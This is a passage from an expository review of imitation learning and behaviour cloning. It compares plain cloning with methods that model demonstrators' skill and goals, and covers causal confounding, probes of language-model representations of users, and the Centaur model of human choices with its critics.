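Robots can fail in the opposite way, by ignoring an instruction because the image makes it unnecessary. *LangForce* (2026) reports on a policy that controls a simulated humanoid robot at a table. Across 24 tasks, the policy succeeded in 47.8% of attempts when trained with instructions and 44.6% when it was trained without them and used only images. The scores were close because the test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the objects on the table revealed the task. A policy could therefore score well on these tasks while ignoring its instructions.

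### Predicting actions without telling people apart

A policy that has learned its demonstrators' goals and skill should at least be able to distinguish very different demonstrators. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, tested this on recordings by many demonstrators, without giving the networks labels for who produced each recording. Each network summarised a recording in 64 numbers and used them to predict actions. They then tested whether a linear probe could identify the demonstrator from the summary.

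Most of the networks computed the summary from a short stretch of earlier observations and actions. Kang and Narasimhan's own method, Behavioral INR, searches for the summary that best turns a shared network into a copy of the demonstrator's whole policy. These are the results on their hardest version of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the demonstrators were programs and the test used situations that had been missing from training:

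| Method | Demonstrators identified | Median squared error in predicting actions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that compresses the history | 76% | 0.313 |
| Transformer that adjusts a shared network | 62% | 0.387 |
| Behavioral INR | 100% | 0.398 |

The network that predicted actions best wasn't the best at telling the demonstrators apart. The second and third methods had almost the same prediction error but very different success at identification. Kang and Narasimhan explain that a network can predict an action from what happened just before it, without forming a summary that distinguishes one policy from another. The averages come from only two runs, and Behavioral INR's error varied a lot between them, so the small differences in prediction aren't reliable, but the gap in identification is much larger. The median also isn't affected by rare large errors, and the situations in which two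 demonstrators behave very differently may be the rare ones.

The results were weaker with people. Behavioral INR identified the correct Formula One driver 19% of the time from car data in unfamiliar racing conditions, compared with 4.8% for random guessing among 21 drivers. The track was easier to identify from its summaries than the driver was.

On Lichess games, Behavioral INR was worse at identifying players than a network that simply read the history. The test held out types of position that several players had reached, to prevent the networks from recognising players by their openings. In the paper's main comparison, the best history network identified the player 70% of the time and Behavioral INR 50%. A fuller breakdown in the appendix gives lower figures for the same kind of test, 49% and 35%, in the same order. In that breakdown, the history network scored 77% on familiar types of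 position, so much of its success depended on which positions players tended to reach rather than on how they chose their moves.

Kang and Narasimhan give several reasons why chess is difficult. There are many possible moves, openings recur from game to game, and several moves are often about equally good, so one move is weak evidence of who played it. This is consistent with Karvonen's finding that a chess network represents skill. Thousands of players share a skill level, and knowing that level helps to predict the moves of all of them. A player's identity may improve predictions too little for a network to learn it.

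### When the demonstrator sees more than the policy

In the brake-light example, the policy had the information it needed but used the wrong part of it. Sometimes the information is missing. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider a policy trained on drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail lights the drivers were watching.

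*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a simple numerical version of the problem. The car in front brakes half the time. The driver behind sees its tail light, slows down when it brakes and speeds up when it doesn't, which is always the right action. The footage doesn't show the tail light, so the driver seems to speed up half the time regardless of the car in front. A clone that reproduces this frequency perfectly is right only half the time. More footage would not help, just as more recordings would not have helped in the game with the prize and the frog, which had the same structure.

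Zhang and colleagues work out exactly when cloning is safe in this respect. Their method starts from a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Let $X$ be the action, $Y$ the outcome that matters and $Z$ a set of inputs that the policy can see. Copying the frequencies $P(X\mid Z)$ is guaranteed to match the demonstrator's results if

$$Y\perp X\mid Z\quad\text{in the diagram with all arrows out of }X\text{ removed.}$$

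The sign $\perp$ means independence. With the arrows out of $X$ removed, the action cannot affect the outcome, so any remaining connection between them must come from something else, such as a tail light that influences both. The inputs in $Z$ must account for all of that connection. If no set of visible inputs does, the clone does worse than the demonstrator in at least one environment that fits the diagram.

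The condition doesn't require a policy to see everything the demonstrator saw. If a driver speeds up whenever a favourite song comes on, and the song doesn't otherwise affect the outcome, the clone can safely speed up at random with the same frequency. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to sequences of actions, using the example of a driver who hears car horns that the recordings leave out. There, an early action may fail the condition without harm if later actions make it irrelevant.

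Extra inputs can also make a clone perform worse. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a simulated ant-like robot that has to cross a maze in a wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the clone has only a compass, and the wind disturbs both the compass and the robot. During training, an eastward wind makes the compass point east and the expert turn right, so the clone learns to turn right when the compass points east. When the wind changes, the clone steers the robot into walls. In the paper's tests, methods that used every available input had a success rate near zero.

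A clone that left out the misleading inputs reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze. This fell to 71% in a large maze and 31% in a longer task with a humanoid robot, which Tagor and colleagues attribute to compounding error. They knew the causal diagram because they had built these environments themselves. Someone with only driving recordings has to guess the diagram, and *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) shows how much can depend on that guess. It treats the brake-light example as another case of a hidden common cause, in which the hazard made the driver brake and the braking turned on the light.

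When the condition in these theorems holds, the clone matches the demonstrator's results whatever the reward is, even though the recordings don't include the reward. A policy can therefore do as well as a skilled driver without working out what the driver was trying to achieve.

### Which shortcuts scale can remove

Yue and colleagues' evidence supports the conclusion that scale should help with causal confusion when a shortcut predicts an action slightly worse than the real reason for it does. This is narrower than the claim on their website that scale is a "practical, robust solution." Copying the last action fails whenever the player does something new, and a large policy with enough data can lower its loss by learning what on the screen prompts the change. The toy braking task and the rise in the image score both fit this account.

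If a shortcut predicts the recordings as well as the real reason does, the loss will be no lower for a policy that uses the real reason, even if the policy is very large. This was nearly the case for the robot's table scenes and for the rule that cars in the left lane turn left. Data in which the shortcut fails would help, such as recordings of the same table with several possible tasks. The larger sets of game recordings presumably contained more situations in which shortcuts fail as well as more images, so the experiment can't show whether quantity or variety made the difference. Yue and colleagues also trained on a small amount of play in which a person took over when an earlier policy got stuck. This may have removed some shortcuts that would have remained after training on ordinary recordings alone.

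Neither a larger policy nor more footage would help in the drone case, because the tail lights aren't in the footage. The maze shows that a policy can also miss an important action that is in the recordings, if the action takes up too few steps to affect the average loss much. A larger policy may eventually learn such details, since learning them lowers the loss a little, but the largest policy tested here still benefited from the instruction.

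Yue and colleagues have released their data and policies, so other researchers could use Wen and colleagues' test to check whether the policies' actions are easier to predict from previous actions than the players' are. Testing whether a policy infers the player's aim would require pairs of recordings that reach the same screen after the same last few actions, but in which the player had earlier been heading for different places. A policy that had inferred the aim would make different predictions for the two recordings, while one that relied only on the current screen and the last few actions would not.

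## Comparisons of plain cloning with methods that model the demonstrator

If a clone already inferred its demonstrators' skill and goals and used them to choose its actions, adding a separate component to estimate them should help little. Several groups have added such a component and compared the result with plain cloning, usually to get better robots or game players rather than to test whether clones infer skill and goals. The methods with the added component often perform better, which looks like evidence that plain cloning doesn't make these inferences.

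These comparisons are rarely even, though. The method that models the demonstrator may receive information that the clone lacks, such as who gave each demonstration, or it may only learn better from few examples. Plain cloning is also trained to predict the demonstrators, mistakes included, while most of the alternatives are designed to act as well as possible. Researchers usually score both on how well they act, so a higher score doesn't show which method predicts people better.

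### How ILEED separates skill from policy

The best-known method that models skill is ILEED, which Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. It assumes that everyone in the data is trying to follow the same best policy $\pi^*$, with varying success. A network $f$ describes each situation $s$ by a short list of numbers, which say how much each of several abilities matters there. Each demonstrator $i$ has a matching list $\omega_i$, which says how good they are at each ability. Their skill in that situation is

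$$\rho_i(s)=\sigma\big(\langle f(s),\omega_i\rangle\big).$$

The angle brackets mean that we multiply the matching numbers and add up the results, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. ILEED then predicts the demonstrator's actions with a blend of the best policy and random choice:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. Someone with a skill of 0.7 in effect follows the best policy 70% of the time and picks at random otherwise. (For continuous actions such as steering, lower skill instead widens the spread of actions around those of the best policy.) Under the rule of noisy rationality, serious mistakes are rarer than slight ones. In ILEED's blend, a weak chess player who picks at random is as likely to give away the queen as to make a slightly inferior pawn move.

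Training adjusts $f$, the lists $\omega_i$ and the policy together to minimise the log-loss on all the recorded actions. After training, the estimate of $\pi^*$ acts without the random part. If every skill is fixed at 1, the method reduces to plain cloning.

Beliaev and colleagues give a small example with three situations and three actions. In the first situation, the best policy takes action 1 with probability 0.8. One demonstrator does the same, while the other, whose skill there is one seventh, takes action 1 with probability 0.4. Their roles are reversed in the third situation, and both follow the best policy in the second. In the first situation, ILEED recovers the 0.8, while a plain clone averages the two demonstrators and gives 0.6. ILEED's average log-loss is 0.807 nats and the clone's is 0.865.

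The clone's loss of 0.865 nats is the lowest possible without the demonstrator's identity or any history. ILEED's loss is 0.807 when it is given that identity, and the gap of 0.058 nats is the mutual information between the action and the demonstrator's identity, given the situation. ILEED's final policy is a better estimate than the clone of what people should have done, but it leaves out their mistakes, so its loss would be 0.934 if we used it to predict an unnamed demonstrator.

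The two policies may act the same way. Blending in random choice adds the same amount to the probability of every action, so it doesn't change which action is most probable. Majority voting removes scattered blunders in chess for the same reason. If ILEED's assumptions hold and data are unlimited, a clone that always takes its most probable action will choose as well as the best policy does. Any advantage for ILEED must then come from how the clone samples its actions or from how well each method learns from limited data.

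### Low skill or a less decisive policy

ILEED also has an identifiability problem. Suppose one person takes the better of two actions 80% of the time and another takes it 65% of the time. The best policy may itself take that action 80% of the time, in which case the first person has a skill of 1 and the second has a skill of 0.5. Or the best policy may always take it, in which case their skills are 0.6 and 0.3. Both explanations fit the recordings perfectly, so the recordings determine only the ratio between the two skills. The rule of noisy rationality has a similar ambiguity between $\beta$ and the scale of the reward.

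Beliaev and colleagues prove that the ambiguity can disappear when situations draw on overlapping abilities. In their example, the second situation requires the abilities used in the first and third, so a person's skills in those two determine their skill in the second. An explanation with a different skill level for everyone in one situation would need different levels in the others too, and would usually stop fitting the data. With more demonstrators, a wrong explanation is even less likely to fit. But the proof assumes that $f$ is known, and in practice ILEED has to learn $f$ from the same recordings.

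### Where ILEED's gains come from

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED beat the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%. Some details suggest that inferring skill was not the only cause of these gains.

The grid-world experiments used ten artificial demonstrators, made by mixing random moves into the play of a trained program. One task was to reach a target without hitting obstacles. When only one of the ten demonstrators was competent, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 and the plain clone 0.18. When all ten were competent, ILEED earned 0.94 and the clone 0.63. There was no difference in skill to infer in the second case, so something else must explain the gap. The networks had hidden layers of only four units, and ILEED's extra parameters may have made such small networks easier to train.

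Another experiment put three tasks in a row, with three demonstrators who were each expert at a different one. Beliaev and colleagues varied how often the demonstrators acted well outside their speciality, and removed parts of ILEED to see which ones mattered. These are the average rewards:

| Policy | Acts well outside speciality 1% of the time | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best demonstrator | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
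| Plain clone | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| ILEED without demonstrators' identities | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| ILEED with one skill level per person | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Full ILEED | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The full method combined the three specialists into a policy that beat each of them when they were bad at the other tasks. This gain depended on knowing who gave each demonstration, because without the identities the method did no better than the clone. The clone never had the identities, and it couldn't have inferred them from earlier moves because its input was only the current situation.

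The clone was better equipped in the robot experiment because its recurrent network could use information from earlier steps. Six people had each recorded 50 demonstrations of a robot arm placing a square nut on a rod. Two were good at the task, two were average and two were poor. When both methods were trained on the 100 demonstrations from one skill group, ILEED's success rate was 6.7 to 8.0 percentage points higher than the clone's. With 200 demonstrations from two groups, the difference fell to between 3.3 and 4.0 points. With all 300, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time.

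ILEED's advantage shrank when the data contained all the demonstrators, though it should have been greatest there if it came from telling good demonstrators from poor ones. The result is consistent with ILEED being better at learning from little data. The clone may also have begun to infer skill once it had enough varied examples, as would be expected if the claim about understanding is right. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and each average comes from only three runs.

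For chess, Beliaev and colleagues used king-and-pawn endgames from Lichess and sorted the players into five groups by rating. ILEED was given the group each move came from but not how the groups ranked. Its skill estimates, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, put all five in the right order, though the top two were almost equal. ILEED's moves lost an average of 3.27 pawns each by Stockfish's evaluation, compared with 4.00 for the clone and 12.30 for random choice. Both policies played very badly, using networks that had only eight hidden units and were not given the rules. Karvonen's much larger clone came to represent skill without any labels, so the clone's worse result here is probably due more to its tiny network than to cloning itself.

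### LEOS-IL: when mistakes have a pattern

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imitating the Imperfect* that people's mistakes are rarely random. Someone may consistently struggle with one part of a task and do everything else well. Their method, LEOS-IL, assumes that each demonstrator draws a share $\alpha_i$ of their actions from a good policy and the rest from an unknown bad one, and that both policies are the same for everyone. It estimates the shares from the demonstrators' identities.

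If everyone contributes the same amount of data, the probability that a given situation and action came from demonstrator $i$ is

$$P(i\mid s,a)=f(s,a)\,\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j\alpha_j}+\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\sum_j(1-\alpha_j)}.$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the probability that the action came from the good policy. LEOS-IL starts with random values of $\alpha_i$ and trains a network for $f$ so that this formula predicts who gave each example. It then sets each $\alpha_i$ to the share of that person's actions that score above 0.5, and repeats both steps. Finally, it trains a new policy in a simulator, using the scores as the reward, and keeps refining the scores during this training.

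The formula gives the same probabilities if we replace every $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$ and every $f$ with $1-f$. The method can therefore sort the actions into two kinds, but it can't identify which kind is good. Pan and colleagues solved this by asking an expert about five examples, and found that one example worked about as well. The anti-rational driver posed the same problem, and solving it also required information from outside the recordings.

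They tested LEOS-IL on simulated robots, with six demonstrators whose shares of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%. GAIL, another method in the comparison, practises in the simulator until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. These are the average rewards:

| Robot | Plain clone | ILEED | GAIL | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,342 | 1,428 | 1,387 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
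| Half-cheetah | 2,318 | 1,526 | 3,036 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 17 | 77 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker | 308 | 440 | 949 | 3,959 | 3,703 |

LEOS-IL estimated the demonstrators' shares with an average error below 0.004. When all six demonstrators were poor, with shares between 5% and 15%, it still ranked them correctly but overestimated every share, by up to about 0.13 on average.

Training in the simulator can't explain LEOS-IL's results by itself, because GAIL also trained there and did badly unless the researchers removed the bad actions first. Identifying the good actions therefore clearly matters for the reward. But predicting these demonstrators accurately doesn't require favouring good actions, since half of what they did was bad. The clone also had no history from which to infer a demonstrator's skill.

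ILEED modelled skill explicitly, but it did better than the clone on two robots and worse on the other two. An explicit method may fail to beat cloning because its model of how people err is wrong, so such a result doesn't show that cloning has already inferred the demonstrators' skill.

The Swimmer result also depended heavily on when training stopped. At the best point in training, the plain clone scored 329, close to the good policy's 340, but its average over the last five saved versions was 21. Pan and colleagues used the true reward to find that best point, which someone with only recordings couldn't do. Still, a clone with no model of skill could evidently swim well at some point in training, even though its final score was low. When training stopped mattered much less for the ant, where the clone's best score was only 2,089.

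### Inferring a goal from a single demonstration

People can spend most of their time in a place they want to leave. For example, someone might be in a room with a stiff door that opens on half of all attempts. They can try the door or leave it alone, and nobody who goes through it can come back. A person who keeps trying the door wants to be in the next room. But if we weight each moment half as much as the one before, they will on average spend two thirds of their weighted time in the first room. A program that infers goals from where people spend their time would wrongly infer that they want to stay.

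Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) use an example of this form in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* to prove that an existing method, forward-backward representations, can misread a demonstrator. Their own method, CIRL, weighs a goal $g$ by how well the demonstration $\tau$ serves it compared with other possible behaviour:

$$P(g\mid\tau)\;\propto\;P(g)\,\frac{\exp\big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)\big)}{Z_g}.$$

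The reward $r_g$ measures progress towards the goal, and $Z_g$ sums the same exponential over every course of action the person could have taken, weighted by how likely the environment is to produce each outcome. If almost any course of action would have satisfied a goal, $Z_g$ is large and the demonstration is weak evidence for that goal.

CIRL infers goals without ever computing $Z_g$. It first trains without demonstrations, by choosing places it has rarely visited and learning to reach them. The goal of each attempt is known, so CIRL can use these attempts to train a network to predict the goal from the behaviour. It can then infer the goal of a single demonstration and reach it.

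CIRL imitated better than forward-backward representations and a simple program that copied the demonstrator's action from the most similar situation, but the main comparisons didn't include plain cloning. CIRL also needed 20 million to 600 million practice steps in a simulator. In several of the tasks, the demonstrator stopped at the goal and stayed there, so taking the last recorded position as the goal was a strong alternative. These experiments support Wantlin and colleagues' theory of how to infer goals, but they hardly test whether plain cloning already infers them.

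### Recognising goals with one clone per goal

GRAIL, a method from Elhadad and colleagues, uses cloning to infer goals. It trains a separate policy on the demonstrations for each possible goal. Given the start of a new journey, it compares each policy's predictions with the observed actions and picks the goal whose policy comes closest.

In one test, an actor in a grid world could reach either of two goals by several equally short routes, but always took the same route to each. Given 20% to 40% of the journey, GRAIL identified the goal perfectly. A program that used reinforcement learning to learn the best routes did about as well as guessing, because it assigned the same value to all the short routes.

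Another actor made needless half-turns before every move. With six possible goals and 30% of the journey visible, the version of GRAIL based on plain cloning had an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means perfect recognition, and the rival scored 0.57. When the actor took the shortest path without extra turns, the rival did better, at 0.87 against 0.79. These results suggest that it helps to assume people are rational when they are, and to imitate them when they have habits that a rational planner wouldn't predict.

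Seven demonstrations per goal and about five seconds of training were enough to build each grid-world clone. Cloning can therefore easily learn how behaviour differs between goals once someone has sorted the recordings by goal. A single clone trained on unsorted recordings would need to make the same comparison between goals to predict as well as possible. Elhadad and colleagues didn't test whether such a clone does this.

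Recognising a goal in this way also doesn't require understanding it. In their illustration, a person always walks to the grocery shop through a park to the north, so if they set off east, they are probably going to work. The clones would pick up this habit without representing what a shop is for, and they couldn't recognise a destination missing from the original list.

### Predicting where the player is heading

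Predictive inverse dynamics models split each decision between two networks. One predicts what the situation will be a little later, and the other predicts which action leads there from the present. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* describes this as asking what an expert would try to achieve. Bain and Sammut divided the problem in much the same way with their two sets of rules for flying a plane.

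In a simple two-dimensional game, plain cloning needed two to five times as many demonstrations as the two-part model to perform equally well. In the three-dimensional game *Bleeding Edge*, where the policies worked from live video, it needed 66% more demonstrations. With 15 demonstrations in that game, the two-part model succeeded 85% of the time and the clone about 60%.

These gains don't show that the clone lacked an inference it could have made. For any future situation $s'$, the rules of probability require that

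$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,P(a\mid s,s').$$

A clone learns the left-hand side, and the two networks give the right-hand side if we average over the futures they predict. With unlimited data and perfect training, the two methods would therefore assign the same probabilities to every action. The only possible advantage of the two-part model is that it may estimate those probabilities better from limited data.

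*When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?* (Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) explains the advantage as a trade-off. Knowing the future situation makes the action much less uncertain, so the second network needs fewer examples, but errors in the predicted future can mislead it. When those predictions are unreliable enough, plain cloning does better. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) adds that the link between a movement and the action that causes it is often simpler and less random than the expert's policy. For example, drivers at a fork take different roads, but they all turn the wheel left to go left.

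A predicted future can also differ from the demonstrator's goal. If a learner driver is drifting towards the kerb by mistake, an accurate model will predict a car near the kerb and then output the steering that takes it there, even though the driver would rather be somewhere else.

### An even comparison

Doering and colleagues' experiment with simulated pedestrians came closest to a fair test because its two networks had the same inputs, labels and aim. The network with explicit estimates was still generally more accurate. But neither network was a plain clone, and the experiment didn't show whether more data would eliminate the difference in accuracy.

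A fair test of cloning would use recordings by many people to compare a plain network with one that explicitly estimates skill and goals. Both would receive the same long histories, with the same identity labels or none, and researchers would compare their log-loss on new people as the amount of training data grew. If an early advantage for the explicit model disappeared, that would suggest that plain cloning needs only more examples to predict as well. Probes could then check whether the plain network had learned to estimate skill and goals itself. If the advantage persisted with ample data and large networks, the plain network would be failing to use information available in the histories.

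## Language models and data on human choices

Language models are the largest test so far of whether plain cloning picks up goals and skill. A base model is trained only to predict text. Companies then train most models further, using examples of good answers and rewards, to turn them into assistants. If an assistant represents something about people, it could have learned it in either stage.

### Reviewers, beakers and Professor Smith

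Besides the toy encyclopedia, Andreas cites experiments with real text as evidence that language models infer and use an author's state of mind.

In the clearest example, Radford and colleagues trained a network with a single layer of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One unit tracked the reviewer's attitude. On film reviews from another website, its value alone predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. By fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value, they could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews. So this base model represents a simple aim, to praise or to condemn, and uses it to choose words. But reviewers express this aim openly, with words like "love" and "awful", so the unit may track the tone of the words so far rather than anyone's reason for writing.

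Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied two pre-trained models, BART and T5, on text adventures and simple laboratory instructions. Linear probes recovered the state of an object, such as whether a beaker was full, with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied it. After the researchers edited the activations to make a full beaker empty, the model never produced an instruction to pour it out. Andreas counts this as a representation of belief, partly because the probes could distinguish facts left open in the text from facts ruled out by it. But laboratory instructions seldom involve someone who is wrong about what a beaker contains, so the experiment can't show whether the model represents a person's beliefs or only the state of the beaker.

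On desires, Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, models answered truthfully about 38% of the time. The rate rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully and wanted to be truthful, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts included information about the test questions. The models evidently had knowledge that they didn't use by default, like Karvonen's chess network after random openings.

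However, the aim was explicit in the helpful prompt, so the result doesn't show whether a model can infer an unstated one. The change in the answers could also reflect goals, skill or both. Professor Smith wants to be truthful but probably also knows more than a conspiracy theorist, and someone who sincerely believes a conspiracy theory may be trying to inform people too.

In one of Andreas's examples, only the character's knowledge changes. Someone drops a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt introduced Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat predicts they will fall at the same rate, but when Pat had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to fall first. The example illustrates the claim but doesn't test whether cloning alone would produce the same ability, because the prompt gave Pat's background and OpenAI had already trained this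 version of GPT-3 to follow instructions.

Andreas suggests that language models often fail to infer authors' aims because hidden variables are hard to learn without labels. Programs that learn grammar from unannotated sentences often settle on the wrong structure, and a few dozen annotated examples help a great deal. Labelling a small number of documents with their authors' aims might help language models in the same way.

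### Can word counts identify the user?

Later work looks for traits of the person an assistant is talking to. Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted linear probes to Llama-2-Chat-13B, a model trained further for conversation, to identify the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of the probes' accuracy requires a language model at all. Garg trained simple classifiers on the same conversations, using only how often words, word pairs and short strings of letters occurred. These are the accuracies in per cent:

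| Trait | Wording alone | Probe after a prompt asking about the user | Probe at the end of the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Gender | 92 | 94 | 91 |
| Education | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 96 | 97 | 95 |

No probe beats the word counts by more than two points. Garg proposes scoring probes by the share of the remaining gap that they close:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

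The floor is the score that simple features achieve, and the ceiling is the best possible score given the whole input. For age, the floor is 98% and the ceiling is 100%, so even a perfect probe could score only two percentage points above the floor.

The conversations cause much of the difficulty. Language models wrote them while playing users with a given trait, and the trait shows in nearly everything the "user" writes. When Garg trained the word-count classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy for gender fell to 76%, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. Garg points out that the model may still represent its users. Chen and colleagues also used the probes in the last column to steer the model's answers, and the word-count results don't bear on that evidence.

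Other probes pass Garg's check easily. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on two base models to detect whether a statement is true. The probes were trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, where they were 97% accurate. A classifier that used word counts and was trained on the same comparisons scored 49%. Researchers could test a probe for expertise in a similar way, by training it on doctors and patients writing about medicine and testing it on lawyers and their clients writing about the law.

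*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) covers 13 user attributes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Probes identified the attributes from a compressed "user vector" almost as well as from the full activations. Wording could also explain this result, unless the attributes are harder to infer from the text used here than from Chen and colleagues' conversations.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) includes an intervention on expertise, which is closer to skill. Its experiments used Llama-3-8B and two versions of Gemma 2, all trained to follow instructions. Adding a direction that represents expertise to the activations in a middle layer raised the reading level of the models' answers, and subtracting it lowered the level. The models therefore use something related to expertise. But a higher reading level doesn't make an answer better, whereas Karvonen's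 intervention in chess produced stronger moves. The instruction training may also have created the link between expertise and reading level, since a good assistant adapts its language to the person asking.

### Centaur: a clone of people in psychology experiments

Psychology experiments record long series of choices between known options in a known task, which ordinary text rarely does. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 160 such experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each experiment as plain text. A typical record contains the instructions to win as many points as possible from two slot machines, B and C, followed by every choice the participant made and its payout.

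Binz and colleagues created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on this collection, called Psych-101. They computed the loss only on the tokens that represent participants' choices, so the fine-tuning is behaviour cloning in the strict sense. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total.

They compared Centaur with the unmodified Llama and with cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists have designed for particular kinds of experiment. The table gives the log-loss in nats, so lower is better:

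| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, a number absent from training | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and a loss of 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments where they were compared.

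Centaur also behaved like people when it made the choices itself. In a task with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. Another task distinguishes people who plan ahead from people who repeat rewarded choices. Different runs of Centaur covered the whole human range, from pure planning to pure repetition. The averaging formula predicts this for a clone of a mixed population, because the first few choices in a run suggest a strategy and the later ones follow it. Binz and colleagues leave to future work how Centaur represents these strategies internally.

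### What happened when critics removed the instructions

Several critics accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute what this implies about the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises Psych-101 as a resource but questions the theoretical claims. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) challenges the inference that a model that reproduces people's behaviour shares their mental mechanisms. Experiments that changed Centaur's input provide more useful criticism for assessing the claim about cloning.

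Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, chose the four tasks that Centaur predicts best and altered the records in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the account of each trial, including the payouts.
- They deleted everything except the participant's key presses.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output J.

Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when only the key presses were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate responses.

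Xie and Zhu reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that Centaur could beat cognitive models without any description of the task, but that on other tasks it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were removed. This resembles how driving policies copy past actions.

The results on key presses are strong evidence that much of Centaur's accuracy comes from patterns in the choices themselves. They don't show that it ignores the task, because every alteration to the records made its predictions significantly worse. Centaur also had its largest leads over the cognitive models on these four tasks, so it could lose a good deal of information and still stay ahead.

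The order to output J is a weaker test of understanding than Liu and Ding suggest. They reason that a model that understood the order would obey it, but Centaur was trained to predict participants, and these participants never received the order. Once the record shows someone pressing another key, a good predictor should predict that this person won't follow the order. The test would be more convincing if it measured only the first choice, before any behaviour had contradicted the order.

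In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, says he thinks Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof but haven't refuted the wider programme. Binz and colleagues had not responded to the magazine's questions about the criticism when the article was published.

### Changing what the participant wants

Instructions usually state the participant's goal. If Centaur predicts choices by inferring that goal, its predictions should change when the goal changes. Deleting the instructions doesn't test this well, however, because earlier choices can also reveal the goal.

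Suppose participants know which of two slot machines pays more. Half are told to win points and half to lose them, and everyone picks the right machine for their goal 90% of the time. Knowing the instruction lowers the best achievable log-loss by 0.368 nats on the first choice, but by only 0.083 nats after two choices and 0.024 after four. An ideal predictor that infers goals would therefore do only slightly worse over a long experiment without the instructions. The same is true of a predictor that has merely learned that people tend to pick the same machine again, so Liu and Ding's first test can't distinguish the two.

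The tests by Binz and colleagues can't do so either, because they change the setting but not the goal. A participant who flies a magic carpet instead of a spaceship, or faces three slot machines instead of two, still wants the largest reward. Centaur's success shows that it can apply what it learned to a new setting with the same goal.

A better test would change the goal halfway through. After 20 rounds, the experimenter could announce that points now count against the participant. A predictor that follows the goal should predict a switch of machines in the next round, before the participant has chosen under the new rule, while one that relies on repetition should not. Real participants would have to do the same experiment, because some would misunderstand the announcement or carry on out of habit, and a good clone should predict that as well.

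### Predicting what people will do on their phones

People using a phone set their own goals, and nobody writes them down. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what 20 people would do next, using four weeks of screenshots from each. The screenshots cover about 1,800 hours in total, and a model that reads images turned them into some 360,000 descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds on average.

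Their system, LongNAP, makes a prediction in three steps:

1. It reads the person's last 16 actions and writes a brief guess about what they are doing.
2. It uses this guess to search its notes on what the same person did earlier.
3. It writes a longer explanation based on what it found, then predicts the next eight actions.

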